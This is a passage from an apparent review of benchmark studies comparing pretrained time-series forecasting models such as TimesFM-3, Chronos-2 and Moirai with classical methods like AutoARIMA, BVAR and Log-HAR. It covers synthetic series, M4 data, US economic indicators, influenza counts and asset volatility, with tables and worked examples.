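Beyond 24 steps, TimesFM-3 has a larger worst case than AutoARIMA, although it is still slightly closer to the best method in the median scenario. The most serious failure is on logistic growth with 200 past values, after which the series stays level near 200. TimesFM-3's average forecast falls to 128 by step 48, Chronos-2's to 146 and TimesFM-2.5's to 98. TimesFM-3's MASE is 8.37, against 2.51 for AutoARIMA and 1.11 for the seasonal naive forecast, which on this non-seasonal series repeats the last value.

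The cause of the false decline is unknown, but the training data may contribute to it. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports controlled experiments on two pretrained models and suggests that some of their failures come from training collections dominated by cyclical series. In such data, a long rise that flattens out is often the top of a cycle. Pretrained models don't always forecast poorly at long horizons, however. On the real traffic and electricity data that Michael and colleagues tested, they were still much more accurate than a non-seasonal ARIMA model at the longest horizons.

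### Limits of the generated series

Generated data rule out leaked test values, but the synthetic series in TimesFM-3's training collection may come from similar processes.

The worst ratio also depends on which methods are compared. In one variation, Ebrahim and El-Kotory drew the parameters of every series at random and made the classical methods test for seasonality instead of giving them the period. The lowest worst ratio among the classical methods fell from 2.12 to 1.58, about the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55. It fell because the seasonal naive forecast was no longer given the period either, which made the best score on two-year histories worse. AutoARIMA was no more accurate on those histories than before. Ebrahim and El-Kotory chose the worst ratio as a summary only after writing down their hypotheses.

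Real series are more varied than the generated ones. Only 49% of a sample of M4 monthly series resemble any series from the nine fixed processes when compared on trend strength, seasonal strength and two other features. Drawing the processes' parameters at random raises this to 76%. Even then, results on the most similar generated series barely predict whether TimesFM-3 or AutoARIMA will do better on a given M4 series (the correlation is 0.06). A forecaster therefore can't reliably choose between them by matching a series to one of the processes.

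The study also covers only series with a 12-step season or no season, and only forecasts without covariates. It doesn't include hourly data with daily and weekly cycles, where pretrained models have their largest lead.

### M4 series with shortened histories

Ebrahim and El-Kotory reused their 1,000 M4 monthly series to test the effect of short histories on real data. The statistical combination and TimesFM-3 are equally accurate on these series when they use the full history. The researchers gave each method only the last 24, 48 or 96 months and scored the same 18-month test period. They always calculated the MASE denominator from the full history, so the columns are comparable.

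| Method | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| Statistical combination | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| AutoETS | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.966 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

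On the M4 series, TimesFM-3 has 11% less error than AutoARIMA with two years of data, 6% less with four years and 1% less with the full history. The generated series showed the same advantage but exaggerated it, with a 42% lead for TimesFM-3 on two years of the seasonal ARIMA process. The M4 series have stronger trends and depend less on their yearly pattern, so missing that pattern adds less error. For the same reason, the seasonal naive forecast is the worst method on M4, although it was the best on the generated series.

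Combining classical methods again removes much of TimesFM-3's lead. Its lead over the statistical combination is 5% with two years of data and disappears with four. Ebrahim and El-Kotory didn't test whether the two-year differences are significant, and leakage is still possible.

Pretrained models also need some history. In Michael and colleagues' test on per-second traffic counts, TimesFM's sMAPE fell from 36% with 180 past values to 21% with 1,260, then rose slightly to 22.5% with 2,460.

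### How much data classical methods need to catch up

Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, tried to find the amount of data at which a classical method first matches a pretrained one. They fitted the seasonal naive forecast, ETS, ARIMA and boosted trees to between 2% and 100% of the training data from 30 public datasets. The pretrained models were Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama, all older than the current leaders.

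On 16 of the 30 datasets, the best pretrained model beat the classical methods at every training size tested. On six, a classical method was ahead when trained on 5% of the data or less. On the other eight, a classical method needed at least 20% of the data to get ahead, and on two of those the pretrained model led again when all the data was used. Where a classical method did get ahead, it needed between 21 and 22,177 observations. Simple features such as length and seasonality didn't predict which group a dataset belonged to.

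With all the training data, the results largely follow the same pattern by frequency as on fev-bench. A classical method is best on all five monthly datasets, and a pretrained model is best on seven of the eight hourly ones. But on data recorded more often than hourly, each type of method is best on three datasets. The classical methods are best on weather, solar power and wind power, where values change very little from one step to the next and simple extrapolation is hard to beat.

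ARIMA's average MASE over the 30 datasets was 1.64, compared with 1.41 for the seasonal naive forecast and 0.88 for the smaller version of Chronos-Bolt. These averages are weak evidence about ARIMA in general, because Jerome and Simon fitted it on at most 200 recent values and limited its season to 24 steps to save time. With 15-minute data, 200 values cover about two days and 24 steps cover six hours, so the model couldn't represent a daily cycle. A few datasets with large errors also dominate the average. ARIMA was the best of the four classical methods on 11 datasets, and the seasonal naive forecast was the best on 7.

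Jerome and Simon recommend starting with a pretrained model if a seasonal series has fewer than 700 training values. The evidence for this is thin. Ten of their datasets fit the description, but six of those had too few values for them to run any classical method on less than 20% of the data. The pretrained models always received the full history as context, even when the classical methods were estimated on only a fraction of it, so the test doesn't show how well pretrained models forecast from short histories. When the classical methods also had all the data, a pretrained model was best on six of the ten datasets and a classical method on the other four, which were all monthly.

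Results on the shortest datasets are also unreliable. Jerome and Simon averaged the many series in collections such as M3 into one, which cancels out much of the noise. The averaged M3 monthly series has 83 values, so its test period has room for only one 17-month forecast. ARIMA's MASE on that forecast was 0.602, compared with 2.061 for the best pretrained model, but one forecast isn't enough to establish a threefold difference.

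The fine-tuning results are more relevant to short series. Fine-tuning with LoRA made the best pretrained forecast 10% to 52% worse on six short datasets. The median improvement across all 30 datasets was 0.6%.

### Failures on elementary patterns

*Foundations without Fundamentals*, by Ghoroghchian, Stein and colleagues, presents SimpleTimeBench, a set of tests on even simpler generated series, such as straight lines, sine waves, exponential growth and pure noise. The series come from 28 processes, and the models forecast 48 steps from 208 past values. The tests cover Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, but not TimesFM-3 or any automatic classical method.

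Chronos-2 follows straight lines almost perfectly but underestimates exponential growth. On exponential series, the actual changes from step to step were 1.9 times as large as the forecast changes, though its error was still 63% lower than that of a forecast that repeats the last value. Fine-tuning on exponential series alone more than halved its percentage error, so normalising the input doesn't make such growth impossible to forecast. AutoARIMA would also underestimate the growth if fitted to the raw values, because its long-range forecasts follow a straight line at best. A forecaster who expects exponential growth can take logarithms first, which turns the curve into a straight line.

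On random walks, where the last value is the best possible forecast, Chronos-2's error was 2% higher than the naive forecast's and Moirai's was 7% higher. On normally distributed noise, all three models came close to the best forecast, the mean. So they do reasonably well on unpredictable series, though *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* reports a tendency to overestimate persistence when it is low. For example, if the last value is 10 above the mean and the true AR(1) coefficient is 0.2, the best forecast is 2 above the mean, but a model that treats the coefficient as 0.5 forecasts 5 above it.

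The models were worst at using a second series that runs ahead of the target. Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave them an exact copy of the target shifted 48 steps earlier, so the input contained the values they had to forecast. On random walks, this lowered Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times the naive forecast's. On the Delaware River, where changes in flow take about 14 hours to travel between two gauges, adding the upstream gauge cut Chronos-2's error by 6%. It cut the error of DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters trained on the river data, by 24%. This left the two models almost equal, with MASEs of 6.74 for Chronos-2 and 6.69 for DLinear. An ARIMA model could use the same information by including the upstream flow from 14 hours earlier as a regressor.

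Some of the results for Moirai and Toto look like the result of a software fault. Adding an unrelated second random walk raised their errors to more than four times the naive forecast's. The increase was almost the same in both models and occurred mainly on processes whose level differs from one series to the next. Scoring forecasts of the wrong series would produce this pattern.

### Running costs and licences

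Pretrained models are not necessarily slower to run. Ebrahim and El-Kotory timed each method on 200 seasonal series of 96 values. The last column shows their timings scaled up to a retailer with 100,000 such series.

| Method | Hardware | Time per series | Time for 100,000 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | One processor core | 9 ms | 15 minutes |
| AutoETS | One processor core | 107 ms | 3 hours |
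| AutoARIMA | One processor core | 2,370 ms | 66 hours |
| TimesFM-3 | Processor, 12 threads | 47 ms | 1.3 hours |
| TimesFM-3 | Consumer graphics card | 25 ms | 42 minutes |

AutoARIMA is slow because it fits many candidate models to each series. The work is easy to split across cores, and 22 cores would finish it in about three hours. For a few dozen series, the difference in speed hardly matters. TimesFM-3 takes 2 to 4 seconds to load and uses about 1.3 gigabytes of memory, however few series there are.

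Licences may matter more to a company than speed. Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, the model's download page, lists the weights under a non-commercial licence. Ebrahim and El-Kotory say that any "commercial or production activity" needs a separate licence. Such activity would include a retailer's stock planning. When the model was released, Jain and Sen said it would also come to BigQuery, Google's commercial data warehouse, within weeks. IBM Research's *ttm-r3* also has a non-commercial licence.

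TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 have the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. On M4, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 are about as accurate as TimesFM-3. On the generated series, however, a company limited to these models would face a larger worst case than with TimesFM-3.

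## Economic indicators and influenza counts

Agencies release most economic indicators monthly or quarterly and influenza counts weekly. Both are hard to forecast because even a long history contains few recessions or severe epidemics, and each one moves many series at once. On monthly and quarterly benchmark data, pretrained models had little or no advantage over a combination of statistical forecasts. Tests on economic indicators alone give a similar result and also show where the individual models fail.

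### 120 US economic series since 1985

In *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar use 120 monthly US series on output, jobs, housing, prices, interest rates and share prices. They make their first forecasts from data up to December 1984, then move forward one month at a time, forecasting up to 12 months ahead. They re-estimate the econometric models as they go and use the pretrained models zero-shot. The main results stop in December 2019, before the pandemic.

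The basic benchmark is an AR(1) model fitted to each series. Economists usually do better with models that draw on many series together, such as a vector autoregression, or VAR. It regresses every series on the recent values of all of them:

$$\mathbf{y}_t = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{l=1}^{p} \Phi_l\, \mathbf{y}_{t-l} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t ,$$

where $\mathbf{y}_t$ lists the month's values and each $\Phi_l$ is a matrix of coefficients. With 120 series and six lags, each equation has 721 coefficients, but the first forecasts rest on only 300 months of data. Ordinary regression can't estimate that many. A Bayesian VAR, or BVAR, starts from the assumption that each series depends at most on its own last value, and moves away from it only as far as the data justify. The assumption is stricter for older values. At a lag of six months, a coefficient has a sixth of the leeway it has at one month.

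The other strong benchmark is a factor model. It summarises the whole collection in one common component, roughly the state of the economy, and adds that component to an autoregression for each series.

The table gives each model's root mean squared error divided by that of AR(1), so a model with a value below 1 did better than AR(1). The first four columns are medians over the 120 series. The last column is the ratio for the model's worst series.

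| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Worst series, 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 0.937 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 1.10 |
| Chronos, first version | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 1.09 |
| Factor model | 0.965 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.10 |
| Moirai 2 | 0.968 | 0.961 | 0.978 | 0.995 | 1.07 |
| BVAR | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.16 |
| Moirai, first version, large | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.991 | 1.001 | 1.44 |
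| TimesFM, early version | 1.014 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 1.001 | 1.48 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.015 | 0.997 | 1.002 | 1.009 | 7.27 |
| Tiny Time Mixers | 1.044 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 1.002 | 2.96 |
| TimeGPT | 1.077 | 1.044 | 1.025 | 1.063 | 1.53 |

Of the models from 2023 and 2024, only Chronos has a lower median than AR(1) at every horizon. Carriero and colleagues also count Moirai and TimesFM as consistently better than AR(1), but TimesFM's median is worse at one month and no better at twelve. Newer models do better, and Chronos-2 has the lowest median at all four horizons, two to three percentage points below the better of the BVAR and the factor model. A year ahead, hardly any model improves on AR(1) for the typical series.

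The study also omits ARIMA, which is a stronger baseline than AR(1). Many of the series are changes rather than levels, and some have a correlation between successive months as low as −0.46, close to the −0.5 of differenced white noise. For differenced white noise, AR(1) has a one-month-ahead error variance 1.5 times that of the original noise. Given a long enough history, an ARIMA model with a moving-average term gets close to the original noise variance, so its ratio in the table would be about $\sqrt{1/1.5}=0.82$. An ordinary ARIMA model may therefore achieve part of the improvement over AR(1).

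### Where the models differ

The medians hide large differences between series. The table compares four models on some of the best-known indicators, again relative to AR(1).

| Series | Months ahead | BVAR | Factor model | Moirai, large | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | 1 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Unemployment rate | 1 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.04 | 1.11 |
| Federal funds rate | 1 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
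| Consumer spending prices | 12 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Housing starts | 12 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Corporate bond spread | 12 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.22 |

The early TimesFM is better on employment and prices and clearly worse on interest rates. Across the group of interest and exchange rates, the median ratios of TimesFM and the large Moirai are between 1.01 and 1.16, depending on the horizon, while those of the first Chronos are between 0.96 and 1.00. On some interest rate spreads, TimesFM's year-ahead forecasts were far off for years at a time, in the late 1980s and again from 2017 to 2019.

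TimesFM forecast the collapse in housing starts during the financial crisis almost perfectly a year in advance, while the BVAR responded late and the factor model missed the depth of the fall. This result may overstate TimesFM's accuracy, because its training data cover those years and a forecaster in 2006 would not have had such data. Carriero and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to expect a change around those dates.

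Leakage could affect the other results too. The training data of Moirai, Lag-Llama and Tiny Time Mixers include much of the database from which the 120 series come. The researchers couldn't retrain these models without it, so they gave the econometric models a similar advantage. They estimated the BVAR and the factor model on all data up to 2022 and scored them on the same forecasts up to 2019. With this advantage, both clearly beat the pretrained models. The result is closer to an upper limit on how much hindsight can improve forecasts than to an estimate of leakage, because the BVAR's coefficients were fitted directly to the outcomes, whereas Moirai trained on 27 billion values and the 120 series contain only about 92,000.

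Fine-tuning TimesFM and the large Moirai on the economic data gave results similar to or only slightly better than zero-shot use. Once a year, the researchers retrained up to 10 million weights in each model, mostly in the final layers, which took about ten hours per model. Retraining all of Moirai's weights led to severe overfitting.

Combining the two kinds of model was more useful. In the hybrid, the researchers use a pretrained model to forecast the BVAR's residuals, the part of the data that the BVAR doesn't explain, and add the result to the BVAR's forecast. At one month, the hybrid lowers TimesFM's ratio on its worst series from 1.48 to 1.15. At three months, the hybrid's median is 0.956, compared with 0.970 for the BVAR alone, but there is no gain at twelve months.

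Carriero and colleagues say the gain arises because the two models' forecast errors are nearly uncorrelated at short horizons. But they calculate the correlation between the models' error ratios across the 120 series, which is 0.07 for the BVAR and TimesFM at one month and 0.59 at six. A low correlation means that the models forecast poorly on different series, though it doesn't establish that their errors offset each other in the same month.

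### Recessions, pandemics and other shocks

Shocks are the hardest part of economic forecasting, and there is little evidence on how well these models handle them. Every model in the study did worse relative to AR(1) in 2020 to 2022 than before, excluding forecasts made between March and June 2020. Only the first Chronos and the large Moirai did about as well as the BVAR and the factor model.

Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025) report better results in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*. They tested Chronos, TimeGPT and Moirai on macroeconomic indicators with little data and with structural breaks, giving each model only past values of the series it had to forecast. The pretrained models matched or beat classical models, including some that use several series. Both kinds of model lost accuracy during rapid shocks, but the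 pretrained models recovered faster. This would be valuable if it held for a new shock, but a model pretrained on other series from the same crisis would also recover quickly. A back-test therefore can't easily separate adaptability from indirect leakage.

Even an accurate pretrained model replaces only part of what economists do with a VAR, because they also use VARs to trace how a change in interest rates affects output and inflation. Chen and Wang point out that the established tools for this analysis don't carry over directly to many modern forecasting models.

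### 101 series from January 2025 to June 2026

Ebrahim and El-Kotory, who also ran the tests on generated series, reduced the leakage problem by testing on recent outcomes. They used the 101 series without gaps since 1990 in the August 2026 edition of FRED-MD, the standard monthly database of US indicators. Each method received the 240 months up to December 2024 and forecast the next 18. Unlike Carriero and colleagues, they forecast the published levels without transforming them first.

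| Method | Mean MASE | Median MASE | Mean MASE from November 2025 | Outcomes inside 80% interval | Quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 0.540 | 0.411 | 0.722 | 91% | 0.241 |
| TiRex | 0.556 | 0.439 | 0.746 | 86% | 0.229 |
| Statistical combination | 0.556 | 0.445 | 0.756 | 88% | 0.250 |
| AutoETS | 0.572 | 0.455 | 0.774 | 91% | 0.262 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.593 | 0.424 | 0.808 | 80% | 0.245 |
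| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 | 0.426 | 0.857 | 84% | 0.242 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.608 | 0.404 | 0.833 | 85% | 0.254 |
| Seasonal naive | 0.896 | 0.664 | 1.145 | 91% | 0.381 |

AutoARIMA has the lowest mean error. TimesFM-3's is 12% higher, but the difference isn't significant. TimesFM-3 differs significantly only from the seasonal naive forecast, which it beats. On the median series the gap is 4%. The difference in means adds up to 6.8 units of MASE over all 101 series, so three or four series on which TimesFM-3 was two units worse could produce it.

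The study traces the high mean to a few series on which TimesFM-3 extended a recent movement much too far. One example is short-term interest rates, which fell in 2024 as the central bank cut them. If a rate has dropped by 0.25 points a month and a model continues the decline for 18 months, the forecast ends 4.5 points lower. If an ARIMA model has one difference and no constant, its forecast levels off instead. This is often safer for a policy rate, because the central bank can stop cutting at any meeting.

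The models' forecast distributions were closer in accuracy. TimesFM-3 and AutoARIMA had almost the same quantile loss, and TiRex had the lowest. AutoARIMA's intervals were too wide in this period, with 91% of outcomes falling inside a range meant to contain 80%, while Chronos-2's coverage was almost exact.

Leakage can't explain AutoARIMA's good result, though it can't be completely ruled out for the pretrained models. Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026, so the study is wrong to describe November 2025 onwards as later than every model's release. The documented real-world data for TimesFM-3 stop in November 2023. Any exposure to the outcomes should have helped TimesFM-3, but its errors were still larger than AutoARIMA's.

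A bigger limitation is that all the forecasts start from the same date. Many of the 101 series move together, so they provide much less evidence than independent series would, and a different start date could change the ranking.

The August 2026 edition also contains corrections to data for months before 2025 that nobody had at the end of 2024. A fully realistic test would use the edition, or vintage, available on each forecast date. *MACROCAST* (2026) presents a pretrained model designed around this requirement.

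### Influenza and the timing of its season

Influenza data have the same shortage of major events. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1,000 weekly values for each of ten US regions, which cover only about 19 winters. Its hospital admissions data cover about three winters.

Economic indicators and influenza counts differ mainly in seasonality. Agencies publish most US economic indicators after removing the seasonal pattern. That leaves mostly trend and persistence, which an ARIMA model can describe with a few coefficients, and fewer repeating patterns for a pretrained model to recognise. Influenza counts keep their yearly wave, which a pretrained model can recognise. A seasonal ARIMA model can also use this pattern if the wave arrives at about the same time each year.

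Suppose these are the percentages of doctor's visits due to flu-like illness, and that this winter's wave is identical to last winter's but two weeks late:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last winter | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| This winter | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

At the end of week 4, a forecaster needs to predict the value for week 5. The simplest ARIMA model with one ordinary and one seasonal difference takes the current value and adds last year's change from week 4 to week 5, which gives $3+(4-6)=1$. The actual value is 5. If the wave had come at the same time as last year, week 4 would have been 6 and the forecast of 4 would have been correct. Estimated coefficients would reduce the error, but the seasonal terms would still refer to the calendar week. A model that matches the recent rise from 2 to 3 with the same rise last winter could forecast 5.

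A strong season favours ARIMA when its timing is regular, and may favour a pretrained model when its timing shifts. In Hong Kong, the influenza season starts unpredictably and sometimes has a second peak in summer, so calendar-based terms should help less there than in a country with one regular winter wave. Chu and colleagues (2026) compared six pretrained models with seasonal ARIMA on 11 years of Hong Kong surveillance data. Ebrahim and El-Kotory caution that such comparisons can't explain why a model works, because nobody knows the process behind real data.

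Past influenza seasons may also be a poorer guide to future ones since COVID. *Influenza-Like Illness Forecasting Using Multisource Data*, a study of surveillance data from Hubei province, China, says that influenza's transmission patterns changed significantly after the pandemic and that it is still unclear whether current models can adapt.

### What the influenza studies compare

Jafari and colleagues come closest to the task that health agencies face. They forecast one to four weeks ahead, using only the figures available on each forecast date, before later corrections. Their own model, which merges several pretrained forecasters, was the most accurate of the 17 neural networks they tested.

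Jafari and colleagues also varied the pretraining data. Pretraining helped most at three and four weeks ahead, especially when the data were related to the target, such as influenza hospital admissions. General collections such as M4 were less useful. This is consistent with having few winters of data, since related data supply more examples of epidemic waves. But these gains are over other neural networks. Jafari and colleagues didn't include a statistical method in the comparison, although they describe such methods as strong baselines in this field.

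In *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation in infectious disease epidemics*, Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues tested five pretrained models on influenza, respiratory syncytial virus, chickenpox, dengue and other diseases. They report strong accuracy at short horizons.

Some influenza tests give models too little history for a seasonal forecast. Many neural network papers use a benchmark with a single national series, in which models receive 36 weeks of history and must forecast 24 to 60 weeks ahead. That history doesn't reach back to the same week of the previous year. Jafari and colleagues object that agencies need forecasts for the next few weeks and that one national series hides regional differences.

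*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It tests models including Chronos-2 and TimesFM on 40 epidemic datasets, two of them on US influenza. The input is 24 observations, less than half a year of weekly data, and the only statistical baseline is the naive forecast. Panja and colleagues left out VARs because long runs of zero cases make the models' coefficients unstable. That reason applies less to influenza, where at most 8% of the values are zero, than to data such as Mexico's Zika counts, where 75% are.

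## Realized volatility of 50 assets

Forecasting volatility is a hard test for pretrained models because their documented training data include little financial data and the statistical baselines are strong. A heavily traded share has thousands of days of price history, enough to estimate a statistical model's coefficients well, and econometricians have spent decades refining simple models of volatility.

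### Realized variance, long memory and HAR

A day's realized variance is the sum of its squared returns over short intervals, usually five minutes, and realized volatility is the square root:

$$RV_t=\sum_i r_{t,i}^2,\qquad \sigma_t=\sqrt{RV_t}.$$

The US stock market is open for 78 five-minute intervals a day. If a share moves by 0.15% in each of them, its realized variance is $78\times0.15^2=1.755$ and its realized volatility is the square root of that, 1.32%. The direction of the moves doesn't matter, so a share can end the day where it started and still have been volatile. Shorter intervals would give more returns, but trades alternate between buyers' and sellers' prices, and this noise would inflate the sum more.

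A GARCH model uses a single squared return to measure each day's variance. If returns within the day are independent and normal with constant variance, the standard error is 141% of the true variance for one squared daily return and 16% for the sum of 78 squared intraday returns. Realized volatility is computed from such a sum, so forecasters can treat it as a nearly observed series and model it directly.

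Volatility has long memory, meaning that its correlation with its own past fades very slowly. For the 40 stocks in Brini's study, the correlation between realized variance on successive days averages 0.60, and after 22 trading days, or about a month, it is still 0.10. In an AR(1) process with the same one-day correlation, it would be 0.00001 by then. ARFIMA models handle this by differencing a series a fractional number of times. Volatility typically needs about 0.4 of a difference, which gives

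$$(1-B)^{0.4}=1-0.4B-0.12B^2-0.064B^3-0.042B^4-\dots$$

The weights shrink slowly, so values from long ago still affect the forecast.

The heterogeneous autoregressive model, or HAR, approximates long memory with an ordinary regression. Its inputs are today's volatility $\sigma_t$ and two means, $\bar\sigma_t^{(5)}$ over the latest five trading days (a week) and $\bar\sigma_t^{(22)}$ over the latest 22 (about a month). The forecast for tomorrow is

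$$\hat\sigma_{t+1}=c+b_1\sigma_t+b_5\,\bar\sigma_t^{(5)}+b_{22}\,\bar\sigma_t^{(22)}.$$

Suppose the intercept is 0.1 and the slopes are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If volatility was 2% today and averaged 1.5% over the week and 1% over the month, the forecast is $0.1+0.8+0.45+0.2=1.55\%$. HAR is an autoregression on 22 past values with only three slopes to estimate. Here, today's value has a weight of 0.469, each of the four days before it 0.069, and each of the other 17 days 0.009.

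Log-HAR fits the same regression to the logarithm of volatility, which limits the influence of extreme days and keeps every forecast positive. The exponential of an average logarithm is below the average volatility, so Brini multiplies by $e^{s^2/2}$ when converting forecasts back to volatility, where $s^2$ is the variance of the regression's errors.

### QLIKE and its asymmetry

Brini's main score is QLIKE:

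$$\text{QLIKE}=\frac{RV}{\widehat{RV}}-\log\frac{RV}{\widehat{RV}}-1.$$

QLIKE is zero when the variance forecast $\widehat{RV}$ equals the realized variance. If the realized variance is 4, a forecast of 2 has a loss of $2-0.693-1=0.307$, while a forecast of 6 has a loss of $0.667+0.405-1=0.072$. Both forecasts miss by 2, so their squared errors are equal, but the QLIKE loss is about four times as large for the forecast that is too low. That suits risk management, where underestimating volatility is more dangerous than overestimating it.

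QLIKE also depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast. Forecasting half the true variance gives a loss of 0.307 both on a quiet day and in a crash, whereas squared error depends mostly on the crashes. Realized variance is a noisy measure of the true variance, but QLIKE still ranks forecasts correctly on average as long as the noise doesn't bias the measure.

### Nine pretrained models and eight econometric ones

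Brini uses 40 US stocks, with data from 2015 to January 2026, and five currency pairs and five futures contracts (corn, crude oil, natural gas, gold and the S&P 500), with data starting in 2009. Each method forecasts the volatility of a single day that is one, five or 22 trading days ahead. The nine pretrained models date from 2024 and 2025 and don't include Chronos-2 or TimesFM-3.

For each asset, Brini divides a model's QLIKE by Log-HAR's and then averages the ratios over the 50 assets. A ratio below 1 means the model forecast better than Log-HAR by this measure.

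| Model | Type | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Time Mixers | Pretrained | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| HAR | Econometric | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |
| Sundial | Pretrained | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
| Log-HAR | Econometric | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ARMA on log volatility | Econometric | 1.006 | 1.051 | 1.133 |
| ARFIMA | Econometric | 1.016 | 1.060 | 1.104 |
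| Multiplicative error model | Econometric | 1.016 | 1.043 | 1.134 |
| Moirai-MoE | Pretrained | 1.025 | 1.077 | 1.147 |
| Moirai 2 | Pretrained | 1.039 | 1.113 | 1.260 |
| Chronos-Bolt, small | Pretrained | 1.057 | 1.092 | 1.180 |
| Chronos-Bolt, base | Pretrained | 1.065 | 1.088 | 1.180 |
| Toto | Pretrained | 1.169 | 1.241 | 1.132 |
| HAR with jumps | Econometric | 1.181 | 1.130 | 1.049 |
| HAR with semivariances | Econometric | 1.216 | 1.147 | 1.050 |
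| HAR with quarticity | Econometric | 1.264 | 1.194 | 1.078 |
| Lag-Llama | Pretrained | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |

Six of the nine pretrained models never beat Log-HAR. TimesFM-2.5 and Sundial match it one day ahead but fall behind at longer horizons. Only Tiny Time Mixers, the smallest model in the study, beats it at every horizon, by 1.1% to 1.6%. One day ahead, it beats Log-HAR on 37 of the 50 assets.

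At the one-day horizon, the pretrained models' ratios range from 0.984 to 1.535, so the choice of pretrained model matters far more than the choice between the best one and Log-HAR. Lag-Llama and Toto account for most of that range, but the other models' ratios still range from 0.984 to 1.065.

The econometric models differ widely too. The three extended HAR models, which add details of each day's returns, are fitted to variance rather than volatility, and that choice explains most of their poor results. When Brini fitted plain HAR to variance, its one-day ratio was 1.187. Eight of the nine pretrained models would have beaten that version of HAR, Tiny Time Mixers by roughly 17%. A researcher could therefore report a large advantage for pretrained models or almost none, depending on how they fitted the baseline.

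Tiny Time Mixers' lead at 22 days comes from the stocks, where its average QLIKE is 0.521 and Log-HAR's is 0.538. On futures, Log-HAR does better, with 0.461 against 0.504. The differences between the two on individual assets are also mostly too small to establish a winner. Brini used the model confidence set, which eliminates models until it can't distinguish those that remain from the best. At one day it kept Tiny Time Mixers for all 50 assets and Log-HAR for 47, but either version of Chronos-Bolt for only three.

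Leakage probably doesn't explain these results. Brini compared each pretrained model's accuracy before and after the date its weight file last changed, using four econometric models as a control for market conditions. None of the 27 comparisons showed a significant change. But for TimesFM-2.5, only 83 trading days came after that date.

### Squared error and forecasts that are too low

Pretrained models look better on squared error than on QLIKE. At the 22-day horizon, TimesFM-2.5's squared error is 5% lower than Log-HAR's, but its QLIKE is 15% higher. Both versions of Chronos-Bolt beat Log-HAR on squared error and lose to it on QLIKE at every horizon.

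The reason is that these models forecast too little variance. Part of the shortfall arises because Brini squares each volatility forecast to get a variance. If tomorrow's volatility is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the best forecast of volatility is 2%, whose square is 4, but the expected variance is $(1+9)/2=5$. For Chronos-Bolt and Moirai 2, the point forecast is the average of nine quantiles, which lowers the forecast further by leaving out the extreme days.

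To measure how much this matters, Brini multiplied each variance forecast by the average ratio of realized to forecast variance over the model's previous 250 forecasts. The second column of the table shows how much realized variance exceeded the original one-day-ahead forecast on average. The other columns compare each model's QLIKE with Log-HAR's. In the last three, Log-HAR's forecasts are corrected in the same way.

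| Model | Shortfall | Original, 1 day | Corrected, 1 day | Corrected, 5 days | Corrected, 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 15% | 0.997 | 0.980 | 1.001 | 1.037 |
| Moirai 2 | 20% | 1.039 | 0.983 | 0.996 | 1.034 |
| Chronos-Bolt, base | 22% | 1.065 | 0.991 | 0.985 | 1.031 |
| Sundial | 13% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.054 | 1.095 |
| Tiny Time Mixers | 5% | 0.984 | 1.016 | 1.016 | 0.982 |

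After the correction, Tiny Time Mixers no longer beats Log-HAR at one or five days, while several models that had trailed Log-HAR now slightly beat it. Tiny Time Mixers had an advantage at short horizons because its forecasts were at about the right level, but the other models follow the daily ups and downs of volatility at least as well. Tiny Time Mixers keeps its lead at 22 days.

The correction also lowers Log-HAR's one-day loss by 2.4%, which is more than the lead of Tiny Time Mixers. A forecaster who already uses Log-HAR could therefore gain more by correcting its level than by replacing it. At 22 days, however, the correction raises Log-HAR's loss by 12.5%. It also needs a record of past forecasts, so a pretrained model that receives it is no longer purely zero-shot.

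Most of the pretrained models forecast better one day ahead when their input is the logarithm of volatility. Taking logarithms also helps HAR, but at longer horizons. With log input, Sundial's one-day ratio falls from 0.999 to 0.975, and Sundial beats Log-HAR on 47 of the 50 assets. No pretrained model with log input beats Log-HAR at five or 22 days. Much of the one-day gain again comes from the level of the forecasts, because converting them back to volatility raises them for most models.

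### Networks trained on volatility itself

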